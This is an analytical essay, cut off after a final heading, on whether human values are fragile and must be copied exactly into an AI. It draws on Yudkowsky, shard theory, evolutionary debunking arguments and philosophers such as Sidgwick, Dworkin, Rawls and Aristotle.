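# Whether human values form a connected system or a list of separate details that must be copied exactly

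## The argument that values must be copied exactly

The fragility of value thesis holds that if a very capable agent, such as an advanced AI, steers the long-run future by a version of human values with one small part missing or altered, most of what would have made that future worth having is lost. Other writers think that human values are connected closely enough for a learner to fill in a missing part or notice a wrong one, or that small mistakes do only small harm. The disagreement matters for AI safety because nobody has written human values down in full, so any AI system that acts on them will act on an approximation.

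The thesis comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) claimed that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system with "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". Metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals. He was answering the cosmopolitan view that we should let the future go its own way and trust other minds to find great value in their own goals. Yudkowsky would count a galaxy of strange beings with aims no human could follow as a success. But if the inheritance fails, he expects a dull future, which he illustrates with a universe tiled with paperclips by a machine that ranks every action by the number of paperclips it leads to.

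The usual illustration of the thesis is a phone number, a comparison that does not appear in the 2009 essay. The earliest dated text to use it appears to be MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, which Yudkowsky (2013) posted on the institute's blog on 5 May. He wrote that getting a goal system 90% right does not yield 90% of the value, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly does not reach somebody 90% similar to him. LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, has an undated wiki entry, *Complexity of value*, that makes the same comparison using a friend's number.

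One wrong digit makes a phone number useless, and the other digits don't help anyone guess the correct one. Comparing human values to a phone number assumes, without evidence, that values work the same way. Readers have replied with the example of a phone book, which is also a list of separate items. Each entry works without the others, so someone who loses one entry out of ten can still call nine friends. Even if values are a list of separate details, then, losing one would not necessarily be a disaster.

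### Values, proxies and optimisation pressure

People value some things for their own sake (terminal values) and others only for what they lead to (instrumental values). Someone saving up for a train ticket to visit a sister wants the money and the ticket instrumentally, but probably values the sister's company for its own sake. The dispute about copying concerns terminal values, because an agent that has those and knows enough about the world can work out for itself that it needs a ticket.

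A value function is a rule that gives every possible state of the world a number for how good it is. Someone who scores every flat they view out of a hundred is using a value function for flats. A proxy is the value function an agent actually has, which its makers meant to match another one. For example, a school that wants educated pupils and pays its teachers by exam marks has given those teachers a proxy.

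Description length is the number of bits in the shortest full description of something, given what the receiver already knows. A regular can order a drink by saying "the usual", while a stranger who wants the same drink has to give the recipe. Older texts on the subject mostly use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the thing, which doesn't account for what the receiver already knows.

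Optimisation pressure is how strongly an agent pushes the world towards the states its value function ranks highest. For example, a pupil puts a little pressure on their exam mark by looking through last year's paper while still mostly learning the subject, and much more by only memorising past answers.

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) illustrates the combined effect of a proxy and optimisation pressure. A man in a wheelchair, whose mother is trapped in a burning building, has a device that makes any outcome he specifies more probable. The device does not understand English, so he specifies his mother's distance from the centre of the building, with greater distances scoring higher. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-floor window and breaks her neck. A stronger device could raise the score further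 by using a nuclear weapon or throwing her out of the Solar System. A human rescuer given the same instruction would have done no harm, because a rescuer would never consider those plans.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) puts these ideas into mathematics. In the paper, f is the human value function and g is the agent's. The developers can guarantee only that g passes some test of closeness to f, not that the two are equal. The agent acts with optimising power k. At k = 0 the probabilities of the states of the world are unchanged, and as k grows, probability concentrates on the states that g ranks highest. In one simple version, the Boltzmann optimiser, the new probability of a state x is proportional to p(x) · e^(k·g(x)), where p(x) is its initial probability.

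Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which makes four possible settings. Humans give 0.9 to the setting in which both trains go straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two settings in which one train makes a needless turn, and 0 to the setting in which both turn and crash. The agent's proxy has the same first three numbers and gives the crash 1.0. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, the formula yields these results:

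| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash under the proxy | Expected human value under the proxy | Expected human value under the true function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The error is the same in every row. Under weak optimization, the proxy misses an improvement of about a tenth of a point, and under strong optimization it loses everything. Any claim about the danger of a slightly wrong value function therefore needs an assumption about how hard the agent optimizes. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their results show only that proxies this bad can pass a test of closeness, and not how often training would produce one. The same limit applies to this example.

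### The five premises

The exact-copy argument is the strongest version of the case that human values are fragile. It is reconstructed from several texts, is stronger than any one of them, and has five premises.

1. Arbitrariness: each human value is an accident, with no deeper reason from which a mind could work it out.
2. Independence: no value can be recovered from the others.
3. Length: the full description of human values is long.
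4. Sensitivity to error: losing or altering any one part ruins the result.
5. Absence of repair: nothing corrects the error afterwards.

These premises imply that a mind that is to carry on human values must get every detail right on the first attempt. It can't derive a missing detail from first principles, because the details are arbitrary, or infer it from the values it already has, because the details are independent. A longer description also leaves more room for error. Someone who copies each digit with 99% accuracy gets a ten-digit phone number right about nine times in ten, but with the same accuracy would copy a description of a thousand independent parts perfectly only about once in 23,000 attempts. An error is therefore almost certain, and under the last two premises it would cause a total and permanent loss.

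Showing that human values came from historical accidents doesn't show that a missing value can't be inferred from the others, because arbitrary details can still be related. French verb endings are an accident of history and can't be derived from first principles, yet a student who has learned half of a regular verb table can fill in much of the rest. Details can also be unrelated without being arbitrary. Each safety rule in a chemistry laboratory has a good reason, but knowing the rule about goggles doesn't help anyone guess the rule about storing acids.

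Yudkowsky nowhere asserts all five premises at this strength. He comes closest in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, where he concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". By 2009 his claim about damage is milder. He writes in *Value is Fragile* that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", though more than one possible blow would, such as leaving out boredom. On this version, some parts of human values are critical and an unknown number of others are not, so premise 4 is too strong. A defender can add that, since nobody knows which parts are critical, a careful engineer has to treat them all as critical. That is sound advice for engineers, but it doesn't show that every part is critical, and it stops applying to any part that someone can show is harmless to get wrong.

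Premise 2 also goes further than its sources. According to LessWrong Wiki, terminal values are "not strictly reducible to one another". The entry supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, and adventure. But irreducible things can still be informative about each other. Height does not reduce to weight, yet someone who knows a person's height can make a fair guess at their weight. The entry also concedes a point relevant to premise 3, that perhaps not all values matter morally and those that do might form a smaller and more tractable set.

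The reconstruction differs most from the texts on whether mistaken values can be repaired. Yudkowsky did warn that values, once shattered, would not come back, because there would be "nothing left to want to bring it back". But he includes metamorals in what must be inherited. He argues that change for the better needs "a criterion of improvement", and that this criterion exists only in human brains. A mind that inherited the criterion along with the morals would have some way to discover that one of its morals was wrong. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) likewise treats inherited human values as a basis for further reflection rather than a fixed copy.

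The 2013 post goes further and recommends indirect normativity, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for having a machine work out what is right by studying how people decide and then idealising that process, for example by asking what they would want if they knew more. Yudkowsky thought that if two projects both managed this, one could hope for results of about equal worth even if the researchers on one project were 20% kinder. MIRI describes the goal there as more like a threshold to clear than a scale on which each further 10% earns more reward. A threshold leaves room for some error above it. On this account, the method of reflection is the part that has to be right. It might be much smaller than the list of values it works on, but a fault in the method could do more damage than a fault in the list.

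All five premises also assume that there is a single original to copy. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt this: whoever selects the values may not represent everyone, the selection may omit or misrank some values, and values change over time. The paper concludes that full alignment is impossible in theory as well as in practice, and it questions whether closer alignment always makes a system's behaviour more acceptable. A defender of the exact-copy argument can answer that people who disagree about a great deal still share most of what a paperclip maximiser lacks. That seems right to me about people, but it makes the target a range of values rather than one exact set, so some differences between the copy and any one person's values must be harmless.

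### Complexity and fragility

Premises 3 and 4 correspond to two theses that the 2013 post lists separately, complexity of value and fragility of value. Complexity of value is the claim that human values have no short full description. If this is true, a goal system generated at random will almost certainly miss them. Fragility of value is the claim that a near miss would do about as much damage as a wide one, which does not follow from complexity alone.

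Four everyday examples show that a description's length and its fragility can vary independently. A random password of twenty keyboard characters takes about 131 bits to describe, and one wrong character locks the user out, so it is both long and fragile. An uncompressed twelve-megapixel photograph takes 288 million bits, but it is robust, because a viewer would probably not notice if a thousand scattered pixels changed colour slightly. A four-digit PIN takes little more than 13 bits, yet one wrong digit makes it fail. The cook's rule of two cups of water to one of rice is also short, but a cook who remembers it as two and a quarter cups still gets edible rice.

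A photograph can survive a few wrong pixels because neighbouring pixels resemble one another and because a slightly worse picture is still useful. The resemblance is a form of redundancy, which means that some information is repeated or implied by other information, so a reader can detect and correct errors. Compression removes redundancy, and a single wrong bit in a compressed image file can spoil a large patch of the picture. This complicates any argument that infers fragility from description length. The shortest description of a thing has no redundancy, so changing one bit of it may do a lot of damage even if the thing itself tolerates small changes. A learner of human values may not receive anything like the shortest description, and people, at least, learn from a great many overlapping examples.

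Writers on AI risk have sometimes conflated the thesis that value is complex with the thesis that it is fragile. *So You Want to Save the World*, an introduction to the field, quotes a summary by the researcher Daniel Dewey, who infers that value is "complex and fragile" because good things seem to come in many kinds that can't be reduced to one another. Diversity and irreducibility are evidence of complexity, but they bear on fragility only in that a longer description has more places for an error to occur, and they don't show how much each error would matter.

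*No Easy Eutopia*, from the research group Forethought, makes a more recent claim that is related to the fragility thesis but concerns outcomes instead of copies. It argues that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value that the best achievable futures would have, and that many futures that look advanced and full of good things fall far short. Someone could accept this and still think that a slightly wrong copy of human values would lead to a future in or near that range.

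### The connected view

The connected view, stated equally strongly, is that human values support and explain one another so closely that a learner with a fair sample of them can infer the rest, much as a fluent speaker can finish a sentence she has never heard before. If the learner gets a value wrong, it notices the conflict with related values and corrects the error using its standards for revising values. Learners that start from somewhat different copies therefore end up with about the same values, and the futures they shape lose little value. This argument is also a reconstruction, and a person can accept one part of it without the others.

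The most ambitious version of the objection denies premise 1, that values are arbitrary. If values rest on reasons, a mind that grasped the reasons could rebuild a value it had never received. If the reasons are also few, then premise 2, that values are independent of each other, and premise 3, that the list of them is long, fail too. A more modest version accepts that values are accidents and denies only premise 2. It holds that values follow patterns, as French verbs do, and that a learner can use the patterns. This also weakens premise 3, because a description of the patterns and their exceptions is shorter than the complete list.

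Another objection to premise 3 is that a system that already knows a great deal about people might need only a short message, just as a barman who knows a customer needs to hear only "the usual". Yudkowsky partly answers this in a May 2024 note at the head of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He says he never doubted that a superintelligence could understand or predict human values, and that his point was about what it would have to want. The barman also has to be willing to pour the drink. Anyone who relies on the system's knowledge has to explain how that knowledge would come to guide its actions.

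One can deny premise 4 without claiming that values are connected. Even if values are entirely separate, a future missing one of them might lose only what that value contributed. Connections can reduce the loss further where they make values partly redundant, because the remaining values then provide some of what the missing one would have.

The version that denies premise 5 relies on correction. It uses the idea of a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which correction leads to the same place, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. If human values have a wide basin, a copy needs only to start somewhere inside it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) makes a related point about small targets. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, and very few genomes of a given size code for working wings, yet aircraft and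 birds are common because design and evolution homed in on them. These examples show that a small target does not guarantee a miss. But aircraft designers could learn from crashes and try again, and natural selection had countless generations of failures to discard. If an agent took control of the future with a wrong value and saw nothing wrong with it, there would be no second attempt unless what it had received already included the means of correction.

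Whether values are connected is a separate question from whether a slightly wrong copy of them is dangerous. The items on a shopping list have almost no connection to one another, so a shopper who forgets the milk still comes home with the bread. But an arch falls when a mason takes out one stone, because its stones hold one another up. In a system of values, the connections that let a learner infer a missing part from the rest could also spread a mistake in one part to all the others.

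## Whether values are accidents of evolution

Premise 1 of the exact-copy argument is that human values are arbitrary, which can mean at least three things. A value might be contingent, meaning that history could easily have produced a different one. It might be unsupported, meaning that nobody has a good reason to hold it. Or it might be unpredictable, meaning that someone who knew all the other values couldn't guess it. Something can be arbitrary in one of these senses but not another. French verb endings are contingent but largely predictable. The British coin series of 1p, 2p, 5p, 10p, 20p and 50p is also contingent, since Britain counted in shillings until 1971, but there is a good reason for it, because shoppers can make up any small sum with a few coins.

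Premise 1 is true only if human values are contingent and unsupported. If they are also unpredictable, premise 2, independence, follows. The evidence usually given for all three properties is the evolutionary history of human motives.

### From one pressure to many drives

*Thou Art Godshatter* (Yudkowsky, 2007) starts from the fact that natural selection favours genes only for the number of copies they leave, which biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Even survival does not count in itself, so selection would not favour steel skin if it reduced an animal's reproductive capacity by 1%.

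One might expect such a process to produce animals that care only about reproducing, and Yudkowsky thinks one is possible in principle. It would not need an appetite, because it would know it had to eat to have descendants. It would give up sweets as soon as they stopped helping it reproduce, and would have no interest in sex with contraception.

Evolution did not produce an animal that sets out to maximise its fitness, partly because the animal would have needed knowledge that nobody had. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and biologists worked out many of the causes of reproductive success, such as reciprocal altruism (helping those who help in return), only in the last century. Without that knowledge, the animal would have done badly. Natural selection could not write the knowledge in as a programmer could, because it can't redesign a whole brain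 at once.

Evolution also built on reward learning, which animals had been doing for millions of years before any of them could reason far ahead. A useful reward comes soon after a behaviour and correlates, over a much longer period, with having offspring. An animal that eats sugary fruit in autumn stores fat, survives the winter and mates in spring, but it doesn't have to know any of this. It eats the fruit because it tastes good. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things that already felt rewarding.

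People therefore want sugar, sex, status, music and the company of their children as ends in themselves, and they keep wanting these things even where they no longer help them reproduce. Yudkowsky describes this as the single goal of reproduction splintering into "a thousand shards of desire".

This is good evidence that human values are contingent, since a species with another diet or another kind of family would have needed other rewards. It is weaker evidence that they are unpredictable. On Yudkowsky's own account, every drive evolved because it correlated with reproduction in our ancestors' environment. A zoologist who learns that a mammal's young depend on milk for months can predict that mothers will be distressed when they lose sight of their offspring. Knowing one drive often helps predict others with the same cause, and the evolutionary account gives no reason to think that human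 drives are an exception.

### Boredom

Yudkowsky's most detailed example is boredom. A diner who always orders the best dish found so far will never learn whether the kitchen makes a better one, but a diner who orders something new every time will eat many disappointing meals. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploitation and exploration, and every animal that can learn faces it. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that boredom began as evolution's way of making our ancestors explore, and that people now want novelty for its own sake. The psychology paper *Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* makes the compatible suggestion that seeking information matters so much to learning that it may have acquired a value of its own, "through evolution or development", while activities that yield no information came to feel boring.

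The human rule for boredom is quite specific. People tire of playing one level of *Super Mario Brothers* repeatedly, and slightly changing the pixels' colours each time would not help. But they don't tire of breathing, or of changing their beliefs when they see new evidence. Yudkowsky proposes that people need novelty at a middle level, between the small operations that keep everything else going and the general commitments that make them who they are. One reader objected that this was Yudkowsky's idea of boredom and not humanity's, since plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way for years. If people differ that much, no single version of the rule is the human one.

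An ideal agent could explore without ever being bored. Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximiser, which would at first put much of its effort into looking for better ways to gather resources and make paperclips. As the search turned up smaller and smaller improvements, it would shift to production and keep repeating the best known method. Exploring is useful to almost any agent, but a lasting taste for novelty isn't, which is why Yudkowsky calls human boredom "just a particular algorithm that evolution coughed out into us" in *Value is Fragile*.

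The taste may be less of a quirk than this suggests. Peterson and Verstynen (2021), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, argue that the goal of exploration should be learning for its own sake, not extra reward. If they are right, learning about an unfamiliar world favours minds that value learning, and an engineer could arrive at curiosity without copying it from people. Yudkowsky could reply that a curious agent would still settle into repetition once it had little left to learn. The result would then explain why minds explore, but it would not guarantee a future that people would find interesting.

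### What a long list shows

Writers who think value is complex often cite Frankena's list of terminal values. It has eighteen entries, from life, consciousness and activity to good reputation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) calls it one of the most comprehensive lists of its kind, and says that almost any philosopher who has addressed the question of what has intrinsic value will find their answer on it. But it has no entry for wilderness or animal species, which some people value for their own sake.

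The number of entries in Frankena's list of values depends on how he grouped them. He didn't list communion with God separately, because he counted it under knowledge and love. He did list pleasure and happiness separately, and he listed harmony twice, once for the things people look at and once for their own lives. Another philosopher could have divided the same values into eight entries or forty.

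Attempts to reduce one value to another are better evidence. The philosopher G. E. Moore asked which things would be good if they existed in isolation. Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself, have to prefer a world containing nothing but pleasure to one that also has knowledge, love and beauty but slightly less pleasure. Moore found that absurd, and most philosophers who have written on the question are not hedonists either. This supports the view that people have several terminal values. But it can't show that those values are unrelated, because Moore's test involves judging each thing in isolation.

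Frankena claims in *Ethics* that all the usual moral virtues derive from two, benevolence and justice, neither of which derives from the other. Honesty is a virtue, for instance, because telling the truth follows from the principles of doing good and treating people equally. He makes the claim easier to defend than it should be, since he would classify a trait that resisted derivation, such as wisdom, as intellectual or religious instead of moral. The virtues are also only one of the eighteen entries, and other philosophers have tried to unify far more than that. Still, in Frankena's view, the long list of moral virtues comes from a short set of principles.

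### Values that grow from experience

Yudkowsky includes helping siblings, discovering important truths, forming strong alliances and arguing persuasively among the things that evolution made rewarding. No sense organ detects an alliance the way receptors on the tongue detect sugar. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that this is a serious obstacle. He thinks that genes almost certainly can't build a circuit that responds directly to thoughts about family, status or death.

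Turner compares the genes to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree during training, but nobody knows in advance where in the network it will be or what form it will take, so nobody can write a program beforehand that finds it and attaches a reward to it. Likewise, a person's concept of death probably forms in the cortex, which Turner thinks starts out more or less random, and it need not form in the same place in everyone. But genes can attach rewards to signals that arrive at a fixed place. For example, they could wire a detector for cute faces to the nerve cells of the retina.

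Turner considers the possibility that concepts always form in the same positions relative to one another, so that a circuit specified by genes could locate them. But the brains of people born blind are organised very differently from those of sighted people. A circuit connected to the place where sighted people represent the concept of a person would miss that concept in someone born blind, so such a circuit can't explain why blind people care about others. By August 2022, Turner thought there was about a 3% chance that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought.

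Turner and the researcher Quintin Pope propose that values come from experience rather than from the genes. In their shard theory, a value is an influence on decisions that rewards build up over a lifetime and that becomes active in certain situations. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from an AI safety centre at Berkeley, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. After enough of these events, the person values the friendship. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, similarly proposes that a small inborn part of the brain steers a much larger part that learns from scratch.

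Genes may have more influence than Turner allows. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope describes an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats hated it and ran away. But when the researchers injected them with a compound that mimics severe salt deprivation, the rats went straight to the sprayer, although all their experiences with it had been unpleasant. Following Byrnes, Pope suggests that the rat's brain contains an inborn predictor of the taste of salt. The predictor learns to link the rat's knowledge of the sprayer to a fixed signal, and when the body runs short of salt, an inborn rule makes anything linked to that signal attractive.

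A critical review posted under Turner's essay makes a similar point about fear. The thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers old circuits in the body, so inborn machinery does respond to some learned ideas. Turner replied that he expected some of this, but did not know whether it gave genes access to a person's mental models. The evidence from rats and salt doesn't settle the matter for values such as justice, which can't be tasted.

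Another difficulty is that twins raised in different families often have similar preferences, which seems odd if experience builds values. Pope's starting guess is that genes and environment matter about equally for any given trait, but he thinks genes work mainly by setting the rewards. For example, someone whose reward system responds strongly to sugar will probably grow up liking sweets. He admits that religiousness is one of the harder cases to explain, but suggests that some people may find awe more rewarding than others do.

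### Whether a common process leaves values related

If values grow in this way, there are several reasons to expect them to be connected. One reward can strengthen many values, as when a smile strengthens a person's liking for company, jokes and generosity. New values can also develop from old ones. A dog that always hears a certain sound before a treat comes to find the sound itself rewarding, and people learn to value things in much the same way. Pope adds that people judge their own preferences, partly under pressure from others, and try to keep the ones they approve of. Imitation also brings a group's values together. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli, 2025) argues that imitation preserves a group's existing values, while learning from rewards changes them when the structure of society changes.

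A learner with similar rewards and a similar upbringing might therefore acquire values that nobody had thought to specify. Pope argues for building AI this way, and compares it to copying a painting. A photograph is more accurate in everything a camera records, but a painter's copy also has the texture of brushstrokes and the smell of paint, even if nobody asked for them. He thinks reproducing the process by which values form is the best protection against leaving out something like boredom. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that a camera offers much finer control over the features one knows about.

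But simple rewards don't have to produce simple values. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* (2022), a critique of shard theory, guesses that describing the inborn reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. The genome is far too small to hold the difference, so it must come from experience. Rebuilding a person's values from the rewards would require much of that experience too. According to *Shard Theory: An Overview*, the theory aims to explain the systematic relationships between an agent's history of rewards and the values it learns. If it succeeded, researchers could predict an agent's values from its reward history, but not necessarily one value from the others.

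A shared origin doesn't make values derivable from one another either, just as knowing the soup on a menu doesn't tell a customer what the dessert is, though both come from the same kitchen. People who learn values in the same way can also end up with different ones. In a separate paper on ultimate values, the goals people treat as the purpose of their lives, Rigoli notes that these vary dramatically from person to person. The learning account makes it more likely that values are related, but it doesn't establish how closely, which a learner would need to know to rely on those relations.

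### Whether anything supports them

Some philosophers think that the evolutionary origin of our values shows that we have no good reason to hold them, a view known as an evolutionary debunking argument. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) explains it with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab grows wild there), but the person no longer has any justification for it.

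The argument about values claims that natural selection shaped our values and that it does not track the truth about what is good. Biology can establish only the first claim. Sharon Street, whose 2006 paper gives one of the best-known versions of the argument, defends the second by arguing that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce. She concludes that the values they passed on are very unlikely to match those truths. Joyce argues that our moral sense evolved to foster cooperation, and that we can explain it completely without supposing that there are any moral truths.

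The epistemic claim is very controversial. Some critics say that the same reasoning would undermine many other beliefs that we have no intention of giving up. Dale and Saad find arguments against all moral values at once the least plausible, because someone faced with an argument against such a large share of their beliefs may do better to doubt the argument. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer make a narrower argument, that evolution undercuts self-interested values but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare. If they are right, at least one human value is not an accident in the sense that premise 1 requires, and a mind that lacked it might reach it by reasoning.

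Street argued against the view that moral facts hold regardless of anyone's attitudes. She did not conclude that people have no reasons. She prefers constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure, such as careful reflection, would yield from people's actual attitudes. Had humans evolved differently, their attitudes and therefore the moral facts would have been different, much as etiquette would be different if people had other attitudes to manners. On this view, human values are contingent but still supported by people's other attitudes. A mind with the procedure and most of those attitudes could perhaps work out some of the ones it lacked.

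Debunking also gives poor support to the exact-copy argument, because someone convinced that human values have no justification has little reason to copy them exactly. Dale and Saad imagine an engineer whose evidence suggests, misleadingly, that evolution has debunked her values. It seems wrong for her to ignore that evidence and build those values into an AI anyway. Yudkowsky avoids this problem because he doesn't regard the origin of a value as an objection to it. He asks "So what?" after pointing out that our tastes for novelty and elegance came from the same blind process as everything else.

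He can defend premise 1 without debunking anything, by arguing that the reasons people give for their values persuade only minds that already share some of those values, so no argument would move a paperclip maximiser. That is plausible, but the exact-copy argument is about a mind that has received nearly all human values and is missing a few. Reasons that would not move a paperclip maximiser might well persuade that mind.

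### What other social species might share

Some values may be less accidental than a liking for chocolate, because evolution might produce them again and again. Animals that meet repeatedly do better if they help those who help them in return, so one might expect reciprocity in other social species, including any that evolved on other planets. Concern for close relatives is another candidate, since relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes.

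Yudkowsky accepts some of this. *In Praise of Boredom* says that evolved aliens might or might not develop roughly our kind of boredom. He names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities most important to the future, and says people might even want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. Aliens with no taste for novelty might play the most exciting level of the most exciting game forever. Aliens who got bored more easily than we do might look at one day of one human life and never look at the rest of us, and their own civilisation would seem chaotic to us.

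Yudkowsky denies that such values appear in every possible mind. Reciprocity spread among animals that needed one another's help, and an AI that could take what it wanted might have no use for it. So even if social species converged on similar values, that would not show that a machine built differently would share them. But he says that if the aliens' boredom were "similar enough" to ours, each civilisation might find the other worth visiting. Boredom is his example of a value whose loss would ruin the future, so on his account even a critical value can differ a little from the human version without disaster.

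## Whether one value can be understood without the others

Premise 2 of the exact-copy argument, independence, is that nobody could recover a missing value from the values they still have. Philosophers have long argued about how values depend on one another and describe at least four kinds of connection. All values might derive from one master value. The meaning of one value might depend on the meanings of others. Judgements about what is good or right might support one another as pieces of evidence do. Or a person might be unable to have one virtue fully without having the rest.

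### One master value

Monists think there is only one ultimate value. Pluralists think there are several, and that they don't reduce to one another or to anything else. Utilitarians are the usual example of monists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* explains that they must treat friendship and knowledge as valuable only because these contribute to happiness.

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick made one of the best cases that human values are connected. He thought that people praise knowledge, beauty and other ideals roughly in proportion to the happiness these produce, and that they tend to make exceptions to moral rules when following them would do harm. For example, most people think it wrong to lie, but would lie to a seriously ill person if the truth might cause a dangerous shock.

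If Sidgwick was right, a mind that cared about happiness and knew enough about people could work out the rule against lying, including its exceptions, even if nobody had ever mentioned honesty to it. Premise 2 would then be false, and so would premise 3 (length). But a mind with a wrong idea of happiness would derive wrong versions of honesty, friendship and every other value.

John Stuart Mill, another utilitarian, gave an account of happiness that makes the derivation harder. He observed, plausibly, that people first want money for what it buys and later want it for itself, and he argued that virtue can become part of a person's happiness in the same way. But if happiness includes whatever people have come to want for its own sake, a mind that knows only that happiness is the goal still has to find out what those things are, and "happiness" starts to look like a name for the list. Monists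 who avoid this problem by valuing only pleasure face Moore's objection about the world that contains pleasure and nothing else.

### Liberty and equality

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a different kind of unity in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011). He thought that people can work out what a value means only by interpreting it in light of others, and he did not derive every value from one source. The philosopher Carl Knight quotes his claim that "all true values form an interlocking network", in which each conviction about what is good, right or beautiful helps support the others.

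Dworkin's main example is liberty and equality, which seem to conflict whenever a government taxes the rich to pay for schools. He removes the conflict by distinguishing liberty from freedom, as a review in The New York Review of Books explains. A government restricts freedom whenever it stops people from doing what they want, including stealing. Liberty is only the freedom that a government would be wrong to restrict. A thief therefore loses no liberty when the police stop him, and a rich taxpayer loses none if the tax is fair. Nobody can tell whether a tax is fair without a view about which distribution of property shows equal concern for everyone, so saying exactly what liberty is requires saying something about equality.

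Dworkin treats private life in the same way. Someone whose colleague asks for an opinion on a bad draft seems to have to choose between being cruel and being dishonest. Dworkin thinks the conflict may disappear once that person has thought harder about what cruelty and honesty are, since telling a writer the truth in time to fix the draft may not be cruel.

On this view, anyone who fully understood liberty would already know something about equality and could use that knowledge to work out part of what equality requires. But a mistake about one value would also lead to mistakes about the other. For example, a learner who thought that equal concern extended only to men would conclude that a law against women owning property took away nobody's liberty.

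Another difficulty is that more than one network of values can fit together. A libertarian can say that liberty includes keeping everything one earns and that equality means everyone having the same right to do so, and these two values don't conflict either. Dworkin could answer that the libertarian's network fits badly with other convictions, such as what a society owes to people born with serious disabilities, but this works only for someone who has those convictions. The mind in the exact-copy argument would have most of them, so it would be better placed to choose between the two networks than a mind that had none.

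### Judgements that support one another

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls described a method for extending moral judgements from familiar cases to doubtful ones. People start with their considered judgements, the ones they make calmly and with nothing to gain, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they have less reason to keep, and they continue until the principles and judgements fit together. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

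Rawls was confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and much less sure how a society should distribute wealth. Someone in his position might explain why racial discrimination is unjust by the principle that people shouldn't be worse off because of things they didn't choose. Nobody chooses their parents either, so the principle also counts against large inherited advantages. The person can accept this conclusion or narrow the principle, but either way, they have used their judgement about race to start answering a question about wealth.

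Richard Brandt, a utilitarian, objected that a person who starts with prejudices may only make them more consistent. This objection is more serious for someone whose starting judgements are mostly wrong than for someone with one mistake among many sound judgements. Rawls left open whether different people would reach the same reflective equilibrium.

Reflective equilibrium aims at coherence, a word philosophers use in two senses. Values can be coherent because they don't contradict one another, or because they support one another. The items on a shopping list are coherent only in the first sense, since needing milk is no reason to buy bread. But if three witnesses who have never met all describe a red van leaving the bank, their accounts are also coherent in the second sense, because each makes the others more believable.

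A mind that checked its values only for consistency could lose fairness without noticing, because removing an item from a consistent set never creates a contradiction. To detect the loss, it would have to check whether its remaining judgements support one another. Suppose it had lost the general idea of fairness but still objected to queue-jumping, to parents who favour one child, and to paying two people differently for the same work. Kindness and honesty don't explain all three objections, so it would have a reason to ask what they have in common, and it might arrive at fairness again. If it had lost the three objections too, it would have nothing from which to work out what was missing.

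### Virtues that come together

Plato's Socrates suggested that courage, justice and the other virtues are all a kind of knowledge. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle claimed more narrowly that virtue in the strict sense needs practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for. He distinguished this from natural virtues, such as the boldness some children have from birth. Without practical wisdom, he thought, a good disposition can do harm, much as a strong man who can't see may fall heavily. He also thought that anyone who has practical wisdom has all the virtues, because judging well in one part of life requires judging well in the others.

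A kind doctor who doesn't care about honesty might hide a fatal diagnosis from a patient who wanted time to say goodbye. To know what would be kind, the doctor has to understand what the patient is entitled to know. Generosity depends on justice in the same way, since a generous treasurer with no sense of justice might give away the club's money.

The usual objection is that many people have some virtues and not others. There are brave thieves and honest cowards. Aristotle could say that a brave thief has only natural courage, but then virtue in the strict sense would be very rare. It is easier to believe a weaker version of his claim, that the virtues help one another and someone who lacks one will exercise the others less well.

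The strict version can support the exact-copy argument. If nobody can have one virtue fully without having them all, then a mind that lacks justice also lacks real kindness and real courage. The virtues would be so closely connected that one omission would spoil them all. The mind could recover if it still had practical wisdom, because it could work out what justice requires. Without practical wisdom, it would have no reliable way to notice what it lacked.

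### Many values without a master

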